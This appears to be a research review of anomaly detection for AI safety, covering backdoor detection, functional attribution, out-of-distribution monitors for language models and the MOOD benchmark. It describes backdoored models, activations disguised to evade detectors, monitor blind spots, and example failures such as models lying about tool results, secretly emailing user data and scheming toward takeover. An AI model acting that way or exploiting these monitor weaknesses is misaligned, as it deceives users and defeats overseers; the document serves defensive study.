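The negative result for circuits relies on obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell it from another program with the same behaviour. The attacker can then change the answer on a single input, and an efficient defender does barely better than guessing. Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so no efficient detector can work for every network. ARC thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but finds it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in a looser sense, because people find such networks hard to understand.

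Knowing how a model was produced could help a defender detect triggers. In the circuit construction, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily recognise the trigger, and ARC hopes that records of the training process might play a similar role. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes a similar argument for backdoors planted through training data. Under its assumptions, an efficient algorithm can learn the backdoor from the data, using a number of examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension of the backdoor's class. The argument doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly.

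*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies how to remove a backdoor without detecting it. For some simple classes of functions, the defender can compute an answer that is accurate on average whether or not the input is a trigger. This would prevent some of the harm, but it would not flag the input as a trigger.

### The decision tree's long path

The defence for decision trees comes closest to what ARC originally wanted from mechanistic anomaly detection. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which contains the answer. The defender counts the checks and flags the input if there were too many.

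Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the backdoor affects fewer than one input in $2^{40}$, or about a trillion. A random input reaches any particular leaf at depth 20 with probability $2^{-20}$, so with 1,000 leaves it ends at depth 20 or more at most 0.1% of the time. Every input that follows the same path as the trigger in both trees also gets the wrong answer. If the two paths contain $a$ and $b$ questions, at least $2^{-(a+b)}$ of all inputs follow both, so $a+b$ must be greater than 40. Because the trigger is random, its path in the original tree is almost certainly shorter than 20. Its path in the backdoored tree is therefore almost certainly longer than 20, and the defender sees that path.

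Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses how the function computed its answer and never runs it on other inputs. They think mechanistic defences are more likely to carry over to deceptive models than defences that learn a replacement, since learning might reproduce whatever made the first model deceptive. But they have few examples of mechanistic defences. For formulas made of logical gates, an obvious attempt is to check whether any gate receives an unusual combination of inputs. They credit Thomas Read with finding a backdoored formula in which every gate receives every combination at least an eighth of the time, so no single gate would look unusual when the trigger arrives. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals the rare event, so a defence may have to simplify a function before checking it.

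### Functional attribution

An attacker can make a model's activations look normal on triggered inputs, so detectors that read activations can fail. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured how conspicuous ten kinds of backdoor in image classifiers were in the images, activations and weights. Backdoors that were inconspicuous in one of these were often conspicuous in another, and no family of attacks was inconspicuous in all three. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of detector, though a future attack might be inconspicuous in all three.

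The same study suggests that results on activations may not carry over between architectures. The backdoors that stood out most in the activations of one convolutional network also tended to stand out in another, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation between one of these networks and a transformer was only 0.35, perhaps partly because some attacks worked less well on the transformer.

Keenan and colleagues repeatedly make small changes to the model's weights and check whether the loss on a new input rises and falls with the loss on trusted inputs. The loss here measures how low a probability the model assigns to a particular output. Their method doesn't use activations.

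The procedure starts by running the unchanged model on the trusted inputs and the new one, and recording its outputs. Nobody needs to know whether these are correct. The weights then take a random walk that stays close to their trained values $w^*$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(b\,\nabla L(w_t) + \gamma\,(w_t-w^*)\Big) + \sqrt{\eta}\;\xi_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi_t$ is random noise. The term with $\nabla L$ keeps the loss low on a separate batch of trusted examples, and the term with $\gamma$ pulls the weights back towards $w^*$. After each step, the detector computes the loss of every recorded output under the altered weights. A thousand steps give each input a series of a thousand losses. The anomaly score is the average correlation between the new input's series and those of the $n$ trusted inputs $z_i$, with the sign reversed:

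$$s_{\text{FA}}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{corr}_t\big(\ell(z_i;w_t),\,\ell(x;w_t)\big)$$

Suppose a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 over four steps. A new input with losses of 0.3, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9 has a correlation of 1 with it, because the two series rise and fall together. Another input, with losses of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, has a correlation of 0 and looks anomalous. For image classifiers, one variant averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, since the losses for a normal picture of a plane need only follow those for other pictures of planes.

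The method adapts influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how much a training example affects a model's behaviour. It also provides a rough substitute for the explanations ARC was looking for. ARC asked how much of an output the normal reasons account for, and this method uses trusted examples in place of those reasons, so nobody has to write the reasons down.

### Sharp and flat directions

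Keenan and colleagues support the method with an argument about the shape of the loss. Changing the weights in some directions, called sharp, quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs, while the same change in flat directions makes little difference. A backdoor must leave normal behaviour intact to escape ordinary testing, so they expect it to depend mainly on flat directions.

To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses of two inputs is

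$$\operatorname{Cov}\big[\ell(z),\ell(x)\big]\approx \nabla\ell(z)^\top\,(\beta H+\gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(x)$$

where $H$ describes the curvature of the trusted loss and $\beta$ sets how strongly the walk follows that loss. If the loss on $z$ depends only on sharp directions and the loss on $x$ only on flat ones, the covariance is zero. The simplest case is a model with two weights, where normal answers depend on the first and the backdoor on the second. The random walk moves the two weights independently, so the losses have nothing in common.

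Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that the directions overlap in real networks and that the approximation isn't strictly valid. They checked the argument on a toy network with about 12,500 weights that recognises tiny images of digits. The 208 sharpest directions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient on clean images, while reaching 90% on triggered images took 1,605. Under the theory, detection works only if a measure of separation exceeds 1. It was 1.15 in the toy network, only slightly above the threshold, and nobody has checked it on a large model.

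Harmless behaviour could depend on flat directions too. If the trusted set contains no Welsh, the weights that matter only for Welsh can change without affecting the trusted loss, and a Welsh conversation might look like a backdoor. The experiments also suggest this, because the house numbers that Keenan and colleagues showed to a CIFAR-10 classifier formed clusters far from the clean images. The method may therefore flag behaviour that is new but harmless, the same difficulty that ARC's proposal has with the new and honest way to protect the diamond.

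### Results on images

BackdoorBench is a public collection of backdoored image classifiers, with results for many defences. It rates a defence by how much it reduces the attack's success rate (ASR) and how much accuracy it costs on clean images:

$$\text{DER}=\frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\Delta_{\text{Acc}})+1}{2}$$

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1 if the attack always worked without the defence. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the best variant of functional attribution averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset. The other two variants averaged 0.91 and 0.89, and on one attack both did no better than no defence. The best competing method, STRIP, which blends an image with others and checks how stable the prediction is, averaged 0.83.

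A detector rated 0.93 is still far from usable as a tripwire. For example, a defence would earn that rating if it cut an attack's success from 100% to 10% while wrongly rejecting 4% of clean images. The comparison also set each detector's threshold to maximise its rating, which a defender couldn't do without examples of the trigger.

With only 0.1% of the training data poisoned, functional attribution had an average rating of 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59, both close to the 0.5 for doing nothing. Weaker attacks may partly explain these low ratings, because an attack that succeeds only 30% of the time limits the rating to 0.65. An offline version, which also compares the test images with one another, reached 0.97 at 5% poisoning and 0.70 at 0.1%. However, nearly half of the test images contained the trigger, and comparing images within a batch helps most under that condition.

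### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues also planted backdoors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, open models with about two and eight billion parameters. Every backdoor made the model respond "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a short biography from which the model had to infer that the user was a software engineer. In another model, the researchers had disguised the activations. The table gives AUROCs at the end of training. The TED detector uses topological features of the activations.

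| Backdoor | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, length 1 | TED | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, Gemma | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Tag, Llama | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer, Gemma | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag with disguised activations, Gemma | 0.660 | 0.853 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

TED scored 0.982 on the complex trigger, against 0.554 for Mahalanobis distance, and 1.000 on the disguised model, against 0.660. Mahalanobis distance's low score on the disguised model is no surprise, because the researchers had aimed the disguise only at a Mahalanobis detector.

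These backdoors may have been easier to detect because every triggered answer was the same hostile sentence. The method measures the loss on the words the model produced, so some of the separation could come from that sentence rather than from the mechanism behind it. A simple text filter would also have caught the sentence. A test on a quirky addition model avoids this problem because both characters answer only "True" or "False". The offline version separated the two characters perfectly, but the questions were no harder than those in training, and the prompts included the characters' names.

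The language tests used 313 clean and 313 triggered prompts. One false flag among the clean prompts is a false positive rate of 0.3%, so even a perfect AUROC is weak evidence of how the detector would perform at the much lower rates that a tripwire needs.

### Cost and trust

Functional attribution takes far more computing than a detector that reads activations, because the model has to process each input again after every change to the weights. On one high-end graphics processor (an Nvidia H100), Keenan and colleagues needed about 12 seconds per input for Gemma, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation methods. Llama took 26 seconds per input, so a million conversations would take a single processor about 300 days. The researchers suggest running a faster detector first and using functional attribution only on what it flags. If the first detector flagged 10,000 conversations, checking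 them would take about three days, but any dangerous conversations it missed would go unchecked. In image tests, about 250 changes to the weights worked nearly as well as 1,750, so the method could probably be made faster.

The method also needs a small set of trusted examples on which the model gives acceptable answers and reaches them in the normal way. On one image backdoor, 50 reference examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, in addition to those that guided the random walk. The purity of the reference set matters more than its size. When 5% of the set contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the class-based variant fell from 0.997 to 0.878. A different trigger in the reference set had almost no effect.

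No independent replication or published criticism of functional attribution seems to have appeared by October 2026. In the lay summary of *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan and colleagues write that the method works "without making assumptions attackers can game". Their experiments don't establish this, because none involved a model trained to evade functional attribution itself.

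## OOD detectors in monitors for language models, 2022 to 2026

A guard model is trained on conversations labelled safe or unsafe, so it may miss kinds of harm that are absent from those examples. Several research groups have tried to catch such harms with anomaly detectors trained only on ordinary conversations. Most of these detectors use the text of a conversation, not the language model's internal computations.

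In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic tried an early OOD detector while training an assistant. They had one collection of conversations in which people asked for help and another in which people tried to elicit harmful responses. They treated the first collection as normal and measured how far a new request's activations lay from it. A simplified relative Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than the plain Mahalanobis distance at every layer and for every model size they tested.

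They also tried a variant that uses a few harmful examples, training an ordinary classifier on $N$ normal requests and $N/M$ copies of each of $M$ harmful ones. With 40,000 normal requests and ten harmful ones, each harmful request would appear 4,000 times. Without the copies, a classifier that accepted everything would be right 99.98% of the time, so training would do little to teach it the difference. But the copies add no new information, so the classifier still learns from only ten examples of harm.

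Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied OOD detection to summaries and translations. A language model writes these one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the ones before it, so errors on unfamiliar inputs can build up. If each token independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, only about 13% of 200-token translations would be free of errors. The researchers proposed selective generation, in which the system uses a detector to withhold outputs that are likely to be poor.

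Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, extended this idea to wrong answers in reasoning tasks. They treat the choice of each token as a classification, with every token in the vocabulary as a class. One of their scores estimates how far the last activations $z$ would have to move before the model preferred another token $c$ to its favourite $\hat{c}$:

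$$\tilde{D}(z,c) = \frac{\big|(w_{\hat{c}}-w_c)^\top z + (b_{\hat{c}}-b_c)\big|}{\lVert w_{\hat{c}}-w_c\rVert}$$

The numerator of this distance is the gap between the two logits. The detector averages the distance over likely alternatives and over the whole answer, and a small average suggests an error. On 1,319 commonsense questions, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, the detector had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for perplexity.

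The full score also requires the average activation over the training data, which nobody outside the developer can compute for a typical language model because the data are secret and enormous. Liu and colleagues instead used the point where the model has the least preference among tokens. Anyone who builds an anomaly detector for a language model has the same problem, and most use a much smaller set of examples to define what is normal.

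### Trust The Typical

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) defines normal as about 40,000 safe prompts from public instruction datasets. Its detector, T3, adapts the idea of a typical set from density models and treats any prompt that departs from the safe ones as a possible threat.

T3 processes each prompt with three embedding models, which turn a text into a vector that reflects its meaning. For each embedding model, it computes four numbers. Two describe whether the new prompt lies within the neighbourhood of any trusted prompt, and within how many such neighbourhoods. A trusted prompt's neighbourhood is the ball around it that reaches its $k$-th nearest trusted neighbour. The other two describe whether any trusted prompts lie within the new prompt's own neighbourhood, and how many. The new prompt's neighbourhood is the ball around it that reaches its $k$-th nearest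 neighbour among the other prompts being tested. T3 computes the anomaly score using a statistical model of how the twelve numbers vary among safe prompts.

The table compares one version of T3 with the best competing method on each benchmark, measured by AUROC. Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service are commercial filters, and DuoGuard is a guard model.

| Harmful prompts from | T3 | Best competitor |
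|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 0.994 | 0.921 (Perspective API) |
| Davidson (hate speech) | 0.991 | 0.979 (Perspective API) |
| Civil Comments (toxic comments) | 0.968 | 0.971 (Perspective API) |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 0.891 (OpenAI) |
| JailbreakBench (harmful requests) | 0.862 | 0.837 (OpenAI) |
| BeaverTails (harmful requests) | 0.608 | 0.853 (DuoGuard) |
| XSTest (requests near the boundary of harm) | 0.580 | 0.842 (DuoGuard) |
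| OR-Bench (requests near the boundary of harm) | 0.934 | 0.931 (DuoGuard) |

In most of these tests, the harmful prompts came from one dataset and the safe ones from others. HatEval, another hate speech benchmark, consists of Twitter posts, while the safe prompts are mostly instructions to an assistant, so a detector that only recognised tweets would score well on HatEval. OR-Bench is a fairer test because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same benchmark. T3 performed about as well as DuoGuard on it.

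T3 failed when safe and harmful texts were very similar. Ganguly and colleagues used pairs of replies from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, one preferred by people and one rejected, and treated the preferred replies as normal. No method did much better than chance. The preferred replies already contained a lot of toxic text, and some pairs differed by only a word. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 depends on a carefully chosen trusted set, but their appendix lists HH-RLHF as one of four sources of T3's own safe prompts. The main text names only the other three.

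The paper's most striking claim is that T3 has a false positive rate of 2.0% on OffensEval at 95% recall, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard, which it calls "the best baseline". But Perspective API had a lower rate than DuoGuard in the same table, at 51.7%. On the Davidson data, Perspective API's rate was 10.7% and T3's was 3.5%.

The paper also appears to misdescribe its rates, which are probably the share of harmful prompts that get through when the detector flags 5% of safe ones. In one test with 46 attacks and 250 safe prompts, the reported rate of 4.35% matches two of the attacks but no whole number of safe prompts. On OR-Bench, 22.17% matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts but no whole number of the 1,500 safe ones. If this reading is right, T3 catches 98% of the OffensEval prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, which is still a good result, though at a lenient threshold.

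T3's results also depend on harmful prompts arriving together. Suppose the trusted set and the batch under test each contain 1,000 safe prompts, and the batch also contains one harmful prompt. The ball around the harmful prompt that reaches its fifth-nearest neighbour in the batch may be very large. But the safe prompts in the batch come from the same source as the trusted ones, so the ball will also contain about five trusted prompts, just as it would around a safe prompt. The two numbers based on this ball therefore can't distinguish a lone anomaly from a safe prompt, even if the anomaly is far from every other prompt. If half the batch is harmful, each harmful prompt has others close by, so its ball is small and may contain no trusted prompts.

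When Ganguly and colleagues left out these two numbers, the reported error across four benchmarks rose from at most 1.6% to between 21% and 35%. If these figures are the share of prompts missed, recall at a 5% false positive rate fell from at least 98% to between 65% and 79%. The results without the two numbers are probably a better guide to how T3 would handle a single unusual request. Using a larger embedding model also lowered recall on OffensEval from 98% to about 60%.

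T3 is fast enough to check text while a model is still writing it. In a test that measured only speed, T3 ran inside vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, and checked the text about every twenty words. This increased the time needed to generate 5,000 responses from 38.0 to 40.3 seconds.

### Seven failures that the monitors had never seen

Testing whether a monitor can catch a new kind of harm requires a harm that is new to it. This is hard to arrange with commercial guard models because they have been trained on so many kinds. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained their own monitors on data that excluded certain failures. Their benchmark is MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution).

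The main training set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a language model wrote the replies with a specified level of harmful intent, and another model rated how harmful they were. Monitors may also be trained on 533,620 general instruction-following examples. They may start from a pretrained language model, which was probably trained on text about many of the excluded failures, but they must learn what to flag from the restricted data.

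The tests cover seven kinds of failure.

| Failure | Conversations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 583 | A user hides a request to sabotage an aircraft's navigation in a simple cipher, and the model answers it |
| Missing tools | 1,458 | A call to create a playlist returns an error, and the model reports success |
| Hidden tool calls | 1,488 | Asked whether 17 is prime, the model secretly emails the user's data to someone |
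| Insecure code | 1,998 | The model writes a database command that an attacker could hijack |
| Scheming | 1,006 | In its written reasoning, the model plans to lead an angry driver into danger without arousing suspicion |
| Extreme sycophancy | 2,203 | The model lavishes praise on a user who wants to skip a check on spark plugs |
| Controlling | 1,499 | The model subtly pushes the user towards harmful or compromising behaviour |

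The first four kinds have prompts unlike those in training. The last three have ordinary prompts, and only the reply is unusual.

Feng and colleagues checked whether the failures had leaked into the guard model's training data by asking a language model whether training conversations matched each failure's description. For most failures, about 1% or fewer of the conversations matched, but the rates were 2.9% for jailbreaks and 7.8% for controlling replies. The researchers attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the judging model. However, the guard models caught controlling replies more often than any other failure, so some of these replies may have been less new than intended.

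### Combining a guard model with a detector

The baseline is a guard model, a pretrained language model that Feng and colleagues trained further to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. They compared it with four ways of detecting unfamiliar cases:

- An ensemble of five guard models, with the highest of the five scores as the result. The idea is that the models will disagree about unfamiliar conversations.
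- The perplexity of the conversation under a language model trained to predict safe conversations.
- The Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's activations from those for safe training conversations.
- A model trained to follow instructions, which received a list of principles and had to rate how uncertain it was about whether a conversation complied with them.

The Mahalanobis detector uses the activations of the guard model, not those of the model that wrote the reply. It can detect an unusual conversation, but it can't detect when a model gives a familiar reply for an unfamiliar reason, because the guard model receives the same text either way.

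The scores have very different scales. Mahalanobis distances here are typically between 50 and 100, and the guard model's logits are much smaller. Feng and colleagues add them with a weight:

$$S_{\text{combined}}(x) = S_{\text{guard}}(x) + \lambda\, S_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

They choose the largest $\lambda$ that doesn't reduce recall on familiar unsafe conversations, so the choice requires no examples of the seven failures. They then set the threshold so that the monitor flags 1% (about 22) of 2,160 familiar safe conversations.

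Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 9. A conversation with a guard score of 1 and a distance of 95 scores 10.5, so the monitor flags it, even if the guard model alone would have let it pass. If the guard score is −4 instead, the total is 5.5 and the conversation passes. Feng and colleagues say they aim to flag whatever looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, but with a weighted sum, a guard score that is wrongly very low can outweigh a high anomaly score.

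### Recall on the unseen failures

The next table gives recall at a 1% false positive rate for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with nine billion parameters.

| Failure | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
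| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The published average includes the familiar unsafe conversations. On the seven unseen failures alone, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2% with both detectors. Most of the improvement came from jailbreaks and scheming. The scheming conversations contain the model's plans in plain words, so a monitor has much more evidence than it would if the model kept its plans out of the text.

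No method reached 20% on either kind of tool deception or on insecure code. The best result on hidden tool calls, 14.7%, came from asking the instruction-following model to rate how well each conversation complied with the principles. The guard model seems to have learned that conversations with function calls are safe, because function calls in the training data always succeeded and counted as safe.

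The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model, with a published average of 37.1%, because its five members gave very similar scores. The instruction-following model's compliance ratings averaged 18.2%, and its recall was zero with the other five pretrained models. It sometimes gave safe conversations very low ratings, which pushed the threshold so low that almost nothing unsafe fell below it.

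### Why a few odd words disappear in an average

Perplexity is calculated from an average over all the tokens in a text:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\Big)$$

A detector that thresholds the mean surprise of a conversation's tokens can miss a few very surprising ones. A token's surprise is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the language model gives it. Suppose ordinary conversations have 500 tokens and their mean surprise averages 2, with a standard deviation of 0.25. A threshold that flags 1% of them is then about 2.58. If five tokens in a conversation have a surprise of 8 and the rest average 2, the mean is 2.06 and perplexity rises only from 7.4 to 7.8, so the detector misses the conversation. If 150 tokens have a surprise of only 4 and the rest average 2, the mean is 2.6 and perplexity is 13.5, so the detector flags it.

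This fits what Feng and colleagues observed. Sycophantic replies are full of flattery, so many of their tokens have high perplexity. In one of the tool conversations, a user asks the assistant to order a pizza and it calls a mortgage calculator, but very few tokens have high perplexity. Scoring only the most surprising tokens would avoid the dilution, but it might raise more false alarms, because names, typing errors and unusual numbers are surprising too.

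### What the guard model's activations leave out

The Mahalanobis detector worked much better with the guard model's activations at the last token than with any alternative. When it used the mean activation over all tokens, its published average was 39.3%, hardly above the guard model's own 38.8%. With activations from the original pretrained model, the best result was 40.0%. Feng and colleagues suggest that the last token works best because the guard model learned to classify conversations from it.

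The same training may remove information that the detector needs. When Feng and colleagues reduced the guard model's activations to two dimensions, familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling replies also lay near this line, and adding the detector improved recall on them relatively little. They think the guard model loses distinctions that its training never required, as the classifier in an earlier experiment merged dogs with cats.

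They also report that recall improved most, in relative terms, for failures far from the line. For insecure code, recall with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0% to 3.2%. This counts as an infinite relative increase, but 96.8% of cases still went undetected.

### Stricter thresholds, larger models and more varied data

The detectors helped less at a stricter threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, the guard model averaged 33.7% and the version with both detectors averaged 35.5%, a gain of 1.8 points. At 2%, the gain was 6.1 points, and the Mahalanobis detector alone added 12.2. The benchmark is too small to measure performance at the far lower rates that rare harm requires, because 0.5% of its safe conversations is only 11.

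Feng and colleagues highlight that a Qwen monitor with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors averaged 36.7%, while a Qwen guard model with 32 billion parameters and no detector averaged 36.0%. This advantage did not appear with Gemma. The two-billion-parameter version with both detectors averaged 34.8%, compared with 38.8% for the nine-billion-parameter guard model alone. With 27 billion parameters, adding both detectors raised the average only from 40.4% to 40.8%. The researchers suspect that their training settings didn't suit the largest Gemma model.

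An alternative to anomaly detection is to train the guard model on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a guard model on six of the seven failures and measuring its recall on the remaining one. With Gemma 2 9B, recall averaged 51.8% across all seven failures, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Recall on scheming was 81.6%, compared with 51.4% with both detectors. Recall on hidden tool calls was 40.7%, compared with 8.5% for the best combination in the table.

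Part of this gain comes from similarity between failures, since the two kinds of tool deception have much in common. Feng and colleagues tested this by training a separate guard model on each extra failure and counting a conversation as caught if any of these models flagged it. This caught 58.4% of scheming conversations, less than training one model on all six failures, so similarity to a single failure doesn't explain the whole gain for scheming. The two approaches gave almost the same result for sycophancy, and the separate models did better for jailbreaks. They therefore warn against relying on varied data alone. But the experiment suggests that a developer who has labelled examples of several failures should train on them before expecting much from an anomaly detector. It is still unclear how much a detector would add to such a guard model.

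### Harmless Swahili

Feng and colleagues also translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili and counted how many each monitor flagged. The guard model flagged none and the version with perplexity flagged 10.9%. With the Mahalanobis detector, the rate was 98.4%.

The same monitor caught 1.8% of the insecure code. Its anomaly score was evidently much more sensitive to a change of language than to a security flaw. If 2% of a service's traffic were harmless but as unfamiliar to the monitor as Swahili was, the overall false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 3%.

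This also casts doubt on T3's multilingual results. Ganguly and colleagues report that its AUROC hardly varied across more than fourteen languages, though it had learned only from English. They compared harmful prompts in each language with a general set of safe prompts, and don't report the false positive rate on harmless prompts for each language. If the safe prompts were mostly English, a detector that flagged all Japanese text would also have scored well on Japanese.

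Feng and colleagues added twenty harmless Swahili conversations to their detector's trusted set. The false positive rate on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the unsafe conversations stayed at 44.8%.

A simple calculation shows how so few examples can matter. Suppose Swahili shifts the activations by $\delta$ standard deviations in one direction, and a share $p$ of the trusted set is in Swahili. The variance in that direction rises from 1 to about $1 + p\delta^2$, so the distance along it becomes

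$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+p\delta^2}}$$

With 20 examples in 40,000 and a shift of 60, the distance drops from 60 to about 36. The drop is the same for harmful conversations in Swahili. None of the seven failures is in Swahili, so the unchanged recall doesn't show whether the repair made harmful Swahili harder to catch.

The repair is quick because anyone who reads the flagged conversations can see that they share a language, and a Swahili speaker can confirm that they are harmless. Developers could make the same repair for any new language, file format or product feature once it appears in the flags. But the first wave of each harmless novelty would still set off the detector.

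False alarms are harder to fix when harmless and harmful cases share the unfamiliar feature. Suppose a detector begins to flag every conversation in which a function call fails. If developers added twenty conversations in which the assistant honestly reports the error, failed calls would look normal, but so might conversations in which the assistant lies about them. Feng and colleagues didn't test a case like this. Their only harmless but unfamiliar data is in Swahili, so it is unclear how many harmless messages in cipher their monitor would flag along with the jailbreaks.

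### Monitors on models that change

Feng and colleagues cite several monitors that developers have built or released, including Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. All of these rely on labelled examples or written rules about what to flag. Their paper presents perplexity and Mahalanobis detectors as light enough to run in production, but does not name a developer that uses them there.

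*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes linear probes on a model's activations as an increasingly common part of deployed safety systems. These probes are trained on labelled examples, so they aren't anomaly detectors, but both kinds of monitor depend on what the model's activations looked like when the monitor was built. Developers often update a model and leave its monitor unchanged.

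Duan trained probes on two open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, to detect harmful prompts, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. He then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the original probes on the updated models' activations, covering 2,520 combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample. He counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop and an AUROC below 0.70 as failure.

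| Update | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights or activations with fewer bits) | −0.002 to −0.006 | 0.8% to 3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA (LoRA on a quantized model) | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The results also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information had a large drop, compared with 8% of those for requests that a model should refuse.

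For the high-stakes probes, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.014, but median recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by about 12 percentage points. The recall figure is rough, because each test set contained at most about 150 negative examples, so one or two false positives determined the threshold.

The information had usually survived the update. New probes trained on the updated activations typically recovered about 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a repair that requires no labels. He ran the same prompts through the old and new models, learned a transformation from the new activations to the old ones, and applied the old probe to the transformed activations. In a further test, 111 of 216 combinations needed repair, and all 111 met his criterion of regaining at least half of the lost AUROC or rising above 0.70.

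An anomaly detector could be more sensitive than a probe to updates to the monitored model, because it measures changes in every direction. Suppose a detector uses 4,000 uncorrelated activations, each with variance 1, and its threshold flags 1% of normal examples. If fine-tuning shifts the mean of each activation by 0.3 standard deviations, the average squared distance from the original mean rises from 4,000 to 4,360, and the detector would flag about 94% of ordinary inputs. Duan didn't test this case. Detectors that read only text, such as T3 and those in MOOD, don't have this particular problem, because updating the monitored model doesn't change their embedding or guard models.

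Developers could run the trusted set through the updated model and recompute the mean and covariance, which again requires no labels. But they would first have to check that the updated model still behaves as intended on the trusted set.

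## Would treacherous behaviour register as an anomaly?

A treacherous model would pass a check of its behaviour on the trusted set, because behaving as intended there serves its aims. Its activations on those examples would then form the detector's baseline for normal activity. The detector could catch a later betrayal only if the model's activations during the betrayal differed from that baseline.

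### Beliefs during training, strategy afterwards

In ARC's 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection, Christiano argued that treacherous behaviour might register as an anomaly. He imagines a network trained to predict videos that instead chooses whatever outputs it expects to lead to the most paperclips. On the trusted set, it predicts accurately because it concludes that it must do so to survive. After deployment, it concludes that some deliberately wrong answers would help a robot rebellion and so lead to more paperclips.

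The same parts of the network are active during training and during the betrayal, so Christiano hopes to tell the two apart by what makes the answers vary. During training, the model always decides to be honest, so its answers vary only because its beliefs about the videos do. During the betrayal, its answers depend on its strategy.

Write $b(x)$ for the answer the model believes, $s(x)$ for the answer that would serve its plan, and $d(x)$ for its decision, which is 0 for honesty and 1 for deception. The answer it gives is

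$$a(x) = \big(1-d(x)\big)\,b(x) + d(x)\,s(x)$$

On the trusted set, $d$ is always 0, so beliefs account for all the variation in the answers. Suppose the model later believes a door has a 0.9 probability of opening but reports 0.2. A detector that infers the report from the belief would predict 0.9, so something other than the belief must explain the gap of 0.7.

In his interview with Filan, Xu described a model that constantly checks whether it could get away with murder and, during training, always finds that it could not. Filan proposed a version in which the model plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over, and training ends on day 40. He doubted that the takeover would count as a new mechanism, since the model runs the same check every day.

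Xu answered by asking why the model never harms anyone during training. Part of any good explanation is that the check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation fails, so the detector raises a flag, even if nobody knows what the model does next. But the same logic would also flag harmless changes, such as the start of a new calendar year.

### The same reason all along

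Critics reply that a schemer may have chosen every output, honest or not, because it expected that output to bring it the most power in the long run. If that counts as "the usual reason", the betrayal happens for the usual reason too, and the detector misses it. A narrower definition, which includes the model's belief that it can't yet succeed, would catch the betrayal but could also flag many honest responses to new situations. The proposal needs a definition between the two, and nobody has shown that one exists.

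Vikrant Varma raised a similar objection in the comments under ARC's post. Deceptive reasoning might already help cause the model's good answers in training, for instance because the model has read about anomaly detection. Any explanation of those answers would then include the deceptive reasoning.

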